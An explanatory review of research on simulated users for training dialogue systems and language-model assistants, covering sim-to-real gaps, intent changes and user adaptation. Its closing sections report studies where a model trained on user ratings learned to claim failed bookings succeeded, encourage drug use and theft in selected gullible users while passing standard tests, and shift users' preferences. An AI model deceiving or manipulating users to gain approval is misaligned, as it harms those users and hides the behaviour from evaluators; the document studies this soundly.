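In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues criticised the usual practice of testing a learned policy with the same simulator used to train it. They fitted three simulators to 697 recorded calls from 97 people to four travel systems, then trained a policy with each simulator for 100,000 cycles. Each policy had to obtain and confirm two cities, a date and a time. In the tests, a policy earned 25 points for obtaining each item and 25 more for confirming it, and lost a point for each system action.

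The simplest simulator was based only on how often each response had followed each system action. The policy trained with it scored 129.9 when tested on the same simulator, higher than the 108.2 that the best of the four original systems had scored with real callers. The same policy scored 62.9 when tested on the most elaborate simulator.

The policy had learned to confirm items in passing without asking a question. In the recordings, callers often spoke after a turn with such a confirmation, presumably because the turn also asked a question. The simple simulator replied whether or not there was a question. The more elaborate simulator often stayed silent when there was none, so the policy wasted turns waiting for a confirmation.

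When tested on the simple simulator, policies trained with the better simulators did about as well as the policy trained with the simple one. A poor simulator is therefore bad for testing as well as training, since it gives good and bad policies similar scores.

All three policies also opened by asking for all four items at once. The original systems had asked for only 24% to 43% of the missing items at a time. Schatzmann and colleagues expected such a question to cause more speech recognition errors, misunderstandings and hang-ups with real callers. None of the three simulators reflected that people are unlikely to answer many questions at once. Testing a policy with a second simulator can expose only flaws that the two simulators don't share.

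They also checked the policies against 643 recordings of real calls. For each call, they measured how closely the system's actions matched each learned policy's preferences, then correlated this with the call's score. The correlation was 0.28 for the policy from the most elaborate simulator and 0.16 for the policy from the simplest. They call the second figure statistically insignificant, although a correlation of that size across 643 calls would normally be significant. This check can't show whether asking four questions at once would work, because none of the original systems did this.

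Lemon and Liu (2007), in *Dialogue Policy Learning for combinations of Noise and User Simulation*, varied the type of simulated caller and the amount of noise. The cooperative caller chose each response about as often as it occurred in recorded travel calls. The uncooperative caller chose at random among all possible responses, including silence. Noise affected only the reward, by lowering the chance that the items the system had collected were right. Lemon and Liu trained each policy on about 8,000 conversations and tested it on 1,000 in every combination of caller and noise. The table gives the average reward.

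| Tested with | Trained: cooperative, low noise | Trained: cooperative, high noise | Trained: uncooperative, low noise | Trained: uncooperative, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, low noise | 73.7 | 74.7 | 54.9 | 54.5 |
| Cooperative, high noise | 49.6 | 50.1 | 21.1 | 25.4 |
| Uncooperative, low noise | 23.7 | 27.8 | 37.6 | 39.4 |
| Uncooperative, high noise | 10.0 | 14.4 | 8.9 | 10.2 |

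Lemon and Liu recommend training for high noise when the conditions are unknown, because those policies did at least as well in nearly every test. Part of that advantage must come from imperfect training, since no policy could beat one that was optimal for the test conditions.

Changing the type of caller had a much larger effect. In Lemon and Liu's low-noise results, the policy trained with uncooperative callers scored 19 points lower with cooperative callers than the policy trained for them. The policy trained with cooperative callers scored 14 points lower with uncooperative callers than the policy trained for them. With high noise, the first difference grew to 25 points, and the policy trained with cooperative callers scored 4 points higher with uncooperative callers than the policy trained for them. These results contradict Lemon and Liu's statement that policies trained with uncooperative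 callers do well with cooperative ones, but not the reverse. Making the simulated user as difficult as possible is therefore not a safe substitute for making it realistic.

Neither study tested its policies on people. The later trial by van Niekerk and colleagues did, and all six of its systems performed worse with people than with the simulator.

### How simulated customers differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured the difference directly for language models. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves airline and shop customers, changes database records and must follow company policy. A language model normally plays the customer, but they had 451 people play the same customers in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and ran the same agent with 31 simulators.

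Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores out of 100. Four of them compare the simulator's conversational habits with people's: style, how much information the user gives, how the user asks for clarification, and how the user reacts to problems. If a habit has rate M in the simulator and H in people, its score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of about 7. The fifth part compares the agent's success rates on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares the simulator's ratings of the agent with people's ratings.

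The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. When an agent asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed just "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the details in full sentences. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the participant in eight. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

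The fifth part of the index is more favourable. At the same level of task difficulty, the agent's success rate with GPT-4o as the customer differed from its rate with people by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with about 8 between different groups of people. A simulator can therefore give a fair estimate of how often an agent succeeds, even though the simulated conversations look quite unlike real ones. That may be enough for some evaluations, but a policy in training learns from the conversations themselves.

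Simulators also rate agents differently. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human-like the agent seemed were higher than people's by 55% of the scale.

τ-bench's automatic reward agreed poorly with people too. It is 1 if the final database matches the expected one and 0 otherwise. People judged the task successful in 71% of the conversations that earned 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that earned 1. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, the association between the reward and people's judgements of success was 0.168. Ratings of efficiency, smoothness and other qualities were almost the same whether the agent had earned the reward or not.

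Zhou and colleagues conclude that the reward misses much of what users care about. Some of the disagreement between users and the reward may come from users' mistakes, because a customer can't see the database and may believe an agent that wrongly reports success. Some of τ-bench's tasks and rewards are also known to be faulty.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a better prompt could fix the simulators. On 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share of messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

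The human conversations are also an imperfect standard. The participants played assigned customers, reading their names, orders and sometimes personalities from a panel beside the chat. Someone with a real refund at stake might be more persistent or know the details better. Zhou and colleagues also kept only the conversations that GPT-5 judged to follow the instructions well enough, which may have removed some of the messier ones. All the participants lived in the United States, and 89% gave English as their main language.

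Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for τ-bench's shop tasks. Changing the language model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Two equally good agents could therefore differ by that much if they were tested with different simulators. The simulators underestimated success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, and these errors can cancel out in an overall average.

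The simulators were also worst at standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Speakers of African American Vernacular English had lower success rates than speakers of Standard American English. A developer who tested only with simulators could easily miss a problem like this.

### Training with different simulators

Simulators can differ from people in ways that don't matter for training, so the most useful test is to train assistants with different simulators and have people compare the assistants. Suh and colleagues did this with a 3-billion-parameter assistant, very small by current standards. They varied only the simulator, keeping the starting model, training method (GRPO) and scoring fixed. Two language models scored each conversation from 0 to 10. These models and the simulator had access to the user's intent, but the assistant didn't.

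All the simulators in the main comparison started from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The basic role-played simulator wrote every user message. A second version began each conversation with a real user's opening message from WildChat, and a third also received a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user. The fine-tuned simulator, built much like UserLM-8B, was trained on 268,636 WildChat conversations and also began with real opening messages.

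For the human test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. Two assistants answered each message side by side, the participant chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply for at least five turns. Ties counted as half a win.

The assistant trained with the basic role-played simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so people saw no clear benefit from the training. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% with the one trained with the role-played simulator (53.4% to 61.1%).

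The table compares this with automatic tests. The first two columns give AI judges' scores out of 100 in conversations with two simulators. The second simulator learned from other WildChat conversations, mostly with newer models, and was not used in training. The third column is for WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations, each with a checklist for judging the reply.

| Training | With basic role-played simulator | With second fine-tuned simulator | WildBench items satisfied | Wins against untrained assistant, judged by people |
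|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 61.1 | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-play | 88.5 | 73.0 | 53.6% | 50.6% |
| Role-play, real opening message | 87.6 | 74.7 | 56.6% | Not tested |
| Role-play, real opening message and persona | 87.6 | 76.8 | 57.7% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.8 | 61.5% | 58.1% |
| Static context, no simulator | 87.8 | 80.9 | 61.0% | Not tested |

Training with basic role-play raised the assistant's score with its own simulator by 20 points, but people had no preference for the resulting assistant. Testing only with the training simulator would have made the training look very successful. The pattern resembles the one from 2005: a policy trained with the more realistic simulator also does well with less realistic ones, but policies trained with the less realistic ones don't do well with the more realistic one.

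Testing with a different simulator helps, but it doesn't replace testing with people. With the second fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained by basic role-play still scored 12 points more than the untrained one. The judges in this test had also supplied the training reward, so the assistant may have adapted to those judges as well as to the simulator. On WildBench, which used different judges, the gain was only 2.5 percentage points.

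This study is much better evidence about transfer than the simulator-only experiments, including Wang and colleagues' comparison of calibrated and role-played simulators. However, it is confounded because the fine-tuned simulator began with real opening messages and the basic role-played one didn't. On WildBench, adding real openings to role-play accounts for 3.0 points of the 7.9 percentage-point gap. Personas add another 1.1, but their effect was too small to distinguish from chance in a direct comparison. If people respond similarly, over a third of the fine-tuned simulator's advantage would come from the openings, but people never tried the better role-played versions.

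The human test also measured preferences for single replies. Each conversation continued from whichever reply the participant chose, so later transcripts mixed replies from both assistants, and neither assistant faced the full effect of its own mistakes. If one assistant asked good questions early, the other would benefit too. The test therefore doesn't measure how much better a whole conversation with one assistant would be than with the other.

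Only one assistant of this size was also trained with each simulator, so part of the difference could be luck in training. Repeating the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant gave the same ranking of simulators on WildBench, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

The static-context result complicates the case for simulation. The assistant trained to write single replies to real transcripts beat every assistant trained with a role-played simulator on WildBench, and tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench gives it an advantage because the test also consists of writing one reply to a fixed transcript. In conversations with simulators, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did better than the static-context assistant by 0.9 to 2.2 points. People never compared the two, so it's uncertain whether even a good simulator trains a better assistant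 than real transcripts do.

### Where the fine-tuned simulator helps

The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over basic role-play was largest in open-ended work: 12.9 percentage points on WildBench's creative writing tasks, 11.8 on role-playing and 10.2 on editing. The difference was not significant in maths or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those subjects depends mostly on whether the assistant can solve the problem. *DRIFT* similarly found that multi-turn training adds little in maths. All the tasks in the human test involved writing, so the 58.1% may overstate the benefit for a broader mix of requests.

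When the fine-tuned simulator was the user, the assistant trained with it had a larger lead over the one trained by role-play with real openings in longer conversations. The gap did not change with length when the role-played simulator was the user. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, but each point on the curve averages over different conversations, grouped by length, and the longer ones may be those with harder requests or dissatisfied users.

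Suh and colleagues also tried larger simulators. They report that size helped the fine-tuned kind but not the role-played kind. Their figures show a smaller contrast:

| Simulator | Size (billions of parameters) | WildBench items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play with persona, older model | 14 | 57.7% |
| Role-play with persona, newer model | 14 | 57.5% |
| Role-play with persona, newer model | 32 | 59.2% |
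| Fine-tuned | 7 | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 14 | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 32 | 64.8% |

In direct comparisons, the assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with the 14-billion version 56.8% of the time. The same increase in size apparently helped a little for role-play with the newer model too, with a win rate of 53.3% (±2.7 points). Increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 14 billion parameters made no significant difference. Still, the 14-billion fine-tuned simulator trained a better assistant than the 32-billion role-played one, so developers can't easily make up for a lack of human data by prompting a larger model.

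A fine-tuned simulator also faces distribution shift. It learned how people reply to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but during the assistant's training it has to reply to an assistant whose behaviour keeps changing. If the assistant takes the conversation beyond what the simulator learned from, the simulated replies may become unrealistic, and the policy can exploit them. Suh and colleagues already had to regenerate their simulator's reply whenever it repeated its previous message. They suggest starting from partial transcripts of real conversations and simulating only a few turns. This would limit the simulator's errors, but an assistant that sees only one or two future turns may never learn that a clarifying question helps later in the conversation.

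*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller benefit from fine-tuning the simulator than Suh and colleagues found. Its 1.5-billion-parameter assistant trained with 4-billion-parameter simulators that all started from real opening messages. The assistant satisfied 28.8% of WildBench items before training, 39.8% after training with a role-played simulator and 40.6% after training with a fine-tuned one, a gap of 0.8 percentage points between simulators. The gap was 5.1 points in Suh and colleagues' experiment with an assistant of the same size.

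The fine-tuned simulator in the newer experiment was more realistic than role-play. Its messages scored 0.75 for statistical resemblance to people's, compared with 0.59 for role-play, on a measure partly based on ConvApparel, a 2026 benchmark for user simulators in conversational recommendation. This large gain in realism hardly improved the assistant. The two experiments differ in their models, judges and rewards, and neither paper isolates why their results differ. No people judged the newer assistants.

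The newer paper also trained simulators to write a private rating of each reply before answering, since users often don't say when they are dissatisfied. With these ratings as the reward, the assistant satisfied 41.4% of the items, about the same as the 41.1% it reached with an outside judge, and training took less than half the computation. In another set of conversations, the ratings correlated with real users' ratings at only 0.38, though this was higher than the 0.24 for role-play with a model of the same size.

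### A low score for a similar simulator

UserLM-8B scored 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, well below GPT-4o at 71.2 and even Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, at 69.5. Yet Suh and colleagues trained their best assistant with a simulator built in much the same way as UserLM-8B. At first sight the results conflict, with Zhou and colleagues' favoring role-play and Suh and colleagues' favoring fine-tuning.

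The most likely explanation is that the task differs from what the simulators were trained on. Both fine-tuned simulators learned from WildChat, where people chat with a general assistant about almost anything. τ-bench gives the simulator a detailed customer to play, with order numbers and conditions, whereas UserLM-8B had learned to work from a vague summary. UserLM-8B sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent, and it gave 4.8 identifying details per message, compared with 2.6 for people. Zhou and colleagues found that agents succeeded less often with the four specialised simulators than with people, which they attribute to the simulators' difficulty in following complex instructions. Suh and colleagues expect their own simulator to have the same difficulty on τ-bench.

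The simulators also differ. UserLM-8B has 8 billion parameters and started from a model without assistant training, while the simulator Suh and colleagues used has 14 billion and started from an assistant model.

The index also does not measure how useful a simulator is for training. One part scores how well the simulator fills in a survey, which UserLM-8B never learned to do, but leaving that part out would lower UserLM-8B's score slightly, to 60.9. More importantly, the index weights its six parts equally, and nobody knows which of them matter for training. UserLM-8B scored 80.0 on the part that covers reactions to problems, against 72.4 for GPT-4o. An assistant might learn more from a user who complains realistically than from one who writes messages of the right length.

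Suh and colleagues compared nine measures of how closely simulators resemble people with the quality of the assistants that each simulator trained. Simulators that stopped at the right time, wrote messages of realistic length and stayed close to the meaning of people's real messages tended to train better assistants. Resemblance in word length and capitalisation was not related to assistant quality. With so few simulators, these results are only a rough guide to which measures to trust, but they show that a simulator's average resemblance to people can be misleading.

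The studies also differed in the people they used. Zhou and colleagues compared simulators with participants playing assigned customer roles, while the simulator used by Suh and colleagues was trained on data from people who brought their own requests to a chatbot. Participants in the writing test chose a topic they knew, which is closer to a real need, but they were still paid to take part.

Each study leaves out what the other tested. Zhou and colleagues trained no agents, so their results don't show whether a simulator that scores higher on their index produces a better agent. Suh and colleagues didn't test customer service and had no theory to predict how large the difference between their assistants should be. A direct test would be to fine-tune a simulator on real customer-service conversations, train one agent with it and another with a high-scoring role-played simulator, and let customers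 with real orders use both agents.

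## Users who change over time

Training on real conversations would remove a simulator's errors, but users would still change. A caller can change their mind halfway through a call. A service can attract callers unlike those its system was trained on, and what the system says can change how callers behave.

In a POMDP, the goal model, P(g'|g,a), describes how a user's goal changes during a conversation. A new population of users requires a new initial belief, a new user model, or both. The goal model can also represent the system's influence on what a user wants, because its probabilities depend on the system's action, a. Such influence complicates the reward, since the caller who judges the conversation may no longer want what they wanted at the start.

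### A goal that changes mid-conversation

Early systems usually assumed that the user's goal stayed constant, or nearly so. BUDS was an exception. Assuming a constant goal makes a system slow to notice a change. Suppose the travel line's recogniser is right 80% of the time and has returned "Boston" three times while the system collected other details. The caller then switches to Austin, and the recogniser returns "Austin" twice. A system that assumes a constant goal still gives Boston a probability of 0.80, while one that allows a 10% chance of a switch between hearings gives Austin 0.74. If the caller doesn't switch, allowing for one lowers the probability of Boston only slightly, from 0.98 to 0.95 after three "Bostons".

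A language model has no such probability to set. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* tests whether models still keep up with changes in what the user wants, using conversations built backwards from existing test questions.

1. GPT 5.1 splits a question with a known answer into a task and a list of conditions. These become the user's final request.
2. It invents wrong values for the user to correct later, such as New York before Brooklyn, and earlier tasks for the user to move on from, such as finding a restaurant before booking it.
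3. A program spreads the changes over the turns and writes the user's messages, mostly from templates with openings like "Wait, I need to correct that".

Every conversation ends with the original question, so the original answer can still be used for grading. The user can reveal a condition, correct an earlier one, or switch tasks. Only corrections and switches change the hidden state, because a revealed condition was already true.

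In the main test, each kind of change occurs twice, making six changes over seven turns. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the nine models, both when the user states everything at once and when the intent changes.

| Model | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
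| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

All nine models lost between 16 and 22 points on school maths problems that they otherwise solve almost perfectly. The software results are harder to interpret because the models had different limits on tool calls. GPT 5.1 scored zero largely because it ran out of its 100 calls per turn, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 had 200. Stronger models have since come out, and they may not lose as much.

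The length of the conversation doesn't explain the losses. GPT 5.1 solved 87.0% of the maths problems after three changes in four turns, and 87.5% when three repeated messages lengthened the same conversation to seven turns. With six changes in seven turns, it solved 82.0%. Task switches reduced scores the most. Two switches lowered GPT 5.5's maths score to 87.5%, while two corrections left it at 97.0%.

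A further test separates knowing what the user wants from acting on it. On database queries with two task switches, GPT 5.5 scored 65%, compared with 80% for the plain question. When the program restated the user's current intent at every turn, the score rose to 75%. A perfect belief about the user would therefore have recovered 10 of the 15 lost points. The model lost the other 5 even though it was told the right goal, presumably because the old material in the transcript interfered.

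Fewer than 50 steps of GRPO on conversations of this kind raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 64% to 76% on maths with changing intent, without lowering its score on plain questions. But the same generator produced the training and test conversations, and its simulated users announce nearly every change. Real users may drift from one goal to another without saying so.

If users change their minds with fixed probabilities, those changes are part of the POMDP and the usual guarantees hold. The belief update is exact, and Liu and colleagues' algorithm can learn the probabilities, provided the user's replies reveal enough. To rely on either result, a developer would have to measure how often real users change their goals, what prompts them, and how clearly they say so. A developer can't get those rates from the benchmark, because its designers chose how many changes to include.

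### New users and new demands

A policy trained on everyone's conversations suits an average user, who may not resemble the current caller. Learning from scratch with each new caller would take hundreds of bad conversations, which few people would tolerate. *Reinforcement learning for dialogue systems optimization with user adaptation* (Carrara, 2019) proposes reusing what the system learned from earlier users who behaved similarly.

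The test was a negotiation game in which a user and a system agree on one of four appointment times. Each side has private costs for each time, and speech errors corrupt some of the proposals. Delay lowers the return, which is at most 2.

1. The program trains a separate policy for each of 100 earlier users.
2. It groups the policies by how often they choose different actions in the same situations, and picks or trains five representatives.
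3. A new user has 25 conversations, in which a bandit algorithm tries the representatives and increasingly favours whichever earns most.
4. The program takes up to 1,200 old conversations from the winner, drops those that the new user's own data make redundant, and trains a new policy on the rest together with the new conversations.
5. It repeats the training as more conversations with the new user come in.

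With hand-written users, this produced clearly higher returns than a single policy for everyone or learning from scratch. With users modelled on four real people, returns and task completion rates were about the same as for those baselines, and only conversation length improved.

Carrara's comparison of policies across users suggests why. The choice of policy could make a large difference for the hand-written users. One gave a return of 1.00 with a policy trained for them and 0.42 with the worst alternative. For the four people, the largest such difference was 0.095. Adaptation can't gain much when one policy already suits everyone, so a developer should measure this difference before building anything elaborate. Four people playing a simple game are too few to show how large the difference is for real services.

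Carrara also tried starting each new user with a cautious policy that avoids actions likely to make them hang up. In a simulated form-filling task, slightly more conversations succeeded with the cautious start than with a riskier one. However, the cautious start did not make learning faster, and the score that counts both success and conversation length was the same.

What users ask for can also change. *Dense Rewards and Continual Reinforcement Learning for Task-oriented Dialogue Policies* (Geishauser, 2024) presents a training environment called RECORD that models a service over 25,000 conversations. The service begins with restaurants and adds attractions, hotels, taxis and trains at intervals. From the 15,000th conversation on, the popularity of each topic changes at random every 1,000 conversations. In the POMDP, a new topic adds states and actions, while a change in popularity alters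 only the initial belief. The policy network comes from *Dynamic Dialogue Policy for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Geishauser, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2022) and can take on new topics without growing.

Ordinary training stops counting rewards when a conversation ends. Geishauser added a "lifetime return" that also counts rewards from later conversations, and had the program adjust some of its own settings as it learns, including how much to explore and how closely to imitate its past behaviour. Adding the lifetime return improved results for both learning algorithms and all three sets of simulated users, and adding the self-adjustment as well gave the best results in all six cases. In a trial on Mechanical Turk, with 75 conversations for each system, people also rated both new versions above the baseline. However, demand had changed only in simulation, so the trial tested the resulting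 policies and not their ability to adapt to changing people.

It is less clear why the lifetime return helps. Geishauser says it helps because it takes future changes into account. But in RECORD, nothing the system does in one conversation affects who comes next or what they want. Later rewards can therefore affect the choice of action only by making short conversations more attractive, since these bring the next reward closer. Some of the gain may come from that, or from a side effect on learning.

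A dialogue policy can still work well when its population of users changes. Cohen, Ryu and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on crowd-sourced data and tested it on real users of the Google Assistant, where it substantially outperformed a supervised model on several measures. Such evidence from a live service is rare. However, the comparison doesn't show how much the change of users hurt the policy's performance, because both systems faced the same users.

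Several guarantees apply to a changed population, but each has a condition. A robust POMDP policy is safe if the new users fall within the set its designer allowed for, and a Bayesian policy learns about them if its model can describe them. Standard results limit how much reward the bandit in step 3 loses while it searches, provided the user behaves consistently. That limit grows with the number of policies to try, which is why Carrara reduced the number from 100 to five.

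Wang and colleagues' bound for simulators could also be used here, with the old population replacing the simulator. It would need an extra term for differences in how conversations open, and a score that depends only on the transcript. A developer would have to estimate how differently old and new users reply to the same transcripts, which requires a sample of conversations with new users. Jiang and colleagues' plan to retrain on logged conversations would collect such samples routinely, but each new policy would suit the users of the previous release.

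### Users changed by the system

Carrara recorded people playing the negotiation game against each other because they would have adapted too quickly to a computer, and their behavior would have changed during the recording. Such change can be harmless, as when people learn to speak clearly to a telephone system. It becomes a problem when training rewards the system for changing its users.

Suppose a booking tool fails and the caller can't see this. If the system admits the failure, 10% of callers press the thumbs-up button. If it instead argues that the trip is a bad idea, a third of callers give up the plan, and half of those press the button. The other two-thirds of callers still press it 10% of the time. In total, 23% of callers now give a thumbs-up, although none of them has a ticket. Reinforcement learning will make the argument more common, because a thumbs-up counts the same whether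 the system gave callers what they wanted or made them want something else.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found almost exactly this. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeatedly collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users and trained the model toward the replies those users liked. In the booking task, it learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and sometimes to talk users out of booking. In therapy-style chats where users rewarded encouragement, it learned to encourage drug use and theft. It also learned to agree with extreme political views. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

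The more worrying result came from a version of the therapy task in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and the others appropriate advice. The background notes for the 2% hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model could also distinguish the two groups by other differences in the notes. In POMDP terms, the user's susceptibility is part of the hidden state, and the model inferred it from what it could observe, as a good dialogue system infers which city a caller wants.

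Averages easily miss such behaviour. A random sample of 500 conversations would include about 10 with these users. On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model.

The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in standard safety data improved scores on the public tests but did little for the therapy task, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from training stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then steered users away from booking, which the filter was worse at detecting.

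Williams, Carroll and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments show that models learn to find and exploit such users, but not how common those users are. They argue that this can happen even if such users are a small minority. The evidence that a model learns to change what people want is weaker than the evidence that it learns to game their ratings. In the therapy task, users already wanted to do the harmful thing. The clearest case of influence is a task in which undecided users ask whether to try something like smoking, and later rate the chatbot more highly if they try it and enjoy it, but the researchers call that setup unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as 10 steps, but it was too unstable to show whether longer horizons make manipulation worse.

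Five months later, real users encountered a related problem in OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, which was also trained partly on user ratings. OpenAI published no test of whether the model had singled out susceptible users or changed any user's preferences.

### Whose preferences should count?

Better ratings would not solve this problem, because a user can sincerely approve of a change they would have objected to beforehand. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the MDP to represent this by adding a variable θ for the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and each value of θ has its own reward function. Including θ in the state, as a POMDP would, describes how people change but leaves open which θ's reward function should be used to evaluate the result. If no policy is best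 under every θ the person might come to have, "the best policy" is undefined until someone chooses how to evaluate policies across the different values of θ.

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and gives it −100 points, but it turns him into a believer who gives each later one 100 points. If the reward comes from Bob's preferences at each moment, converting him produces a net gain from the third step onward. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple class of models in which preferences can change once and never change back. If the changed person yields a higher average reward in the long run than the unchanged one ever could, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes them, because the gain continues after the one-time loss.

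This makes Geishauser's lifetime return riskier outside RECORD, whose simulated users never come back. Because real customers do, a return that runs across conversations would reward the agent for whatever makes them easier to please next time. Shortening the horizon doesn't fully solve the problem, because a short horizon counts the immediate reward from clickbait but misses the user's later loss of trust.

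Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count.

| Objective | Who judges each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at that moment | Rewards making users easier to please |
| Final reward | The user at the end | Ignores any earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | Can lock in preferences the user would have outgrown |
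| Natural shifts | The user as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them change for the better |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at that moment, with influence forbidden | May leave almost nothing the system can do |
| Myopic reward | The user at that moment, with no looking ahead | Still permits clickbait, and limits ability |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer selects | The designer must know which set is right |
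| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of the user, each of whom must be at least as well off as without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The initial reward holds a dialogue system to what the caller first asked for, which makes it look like the safest choice, but it would penalise the system for telling a caller something that gives them a good reason to change their mind. It also doesn't prevent the system from influencing the user. In another example, a man dreams of being a poet, and a system that serves this ambition turns him into someone who hates being one.

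Only the last objective has a guarantee that covers everyone the user might become, and that guarantee holds by definition. To apply the objective, a developer would need to know how users' preferences develop without the system, which a trial could estimate by withholding the system from a random group. The developer would also need the preferences of every version of the user that some policy could produce, but can't ask most of these versions because they will never exist.
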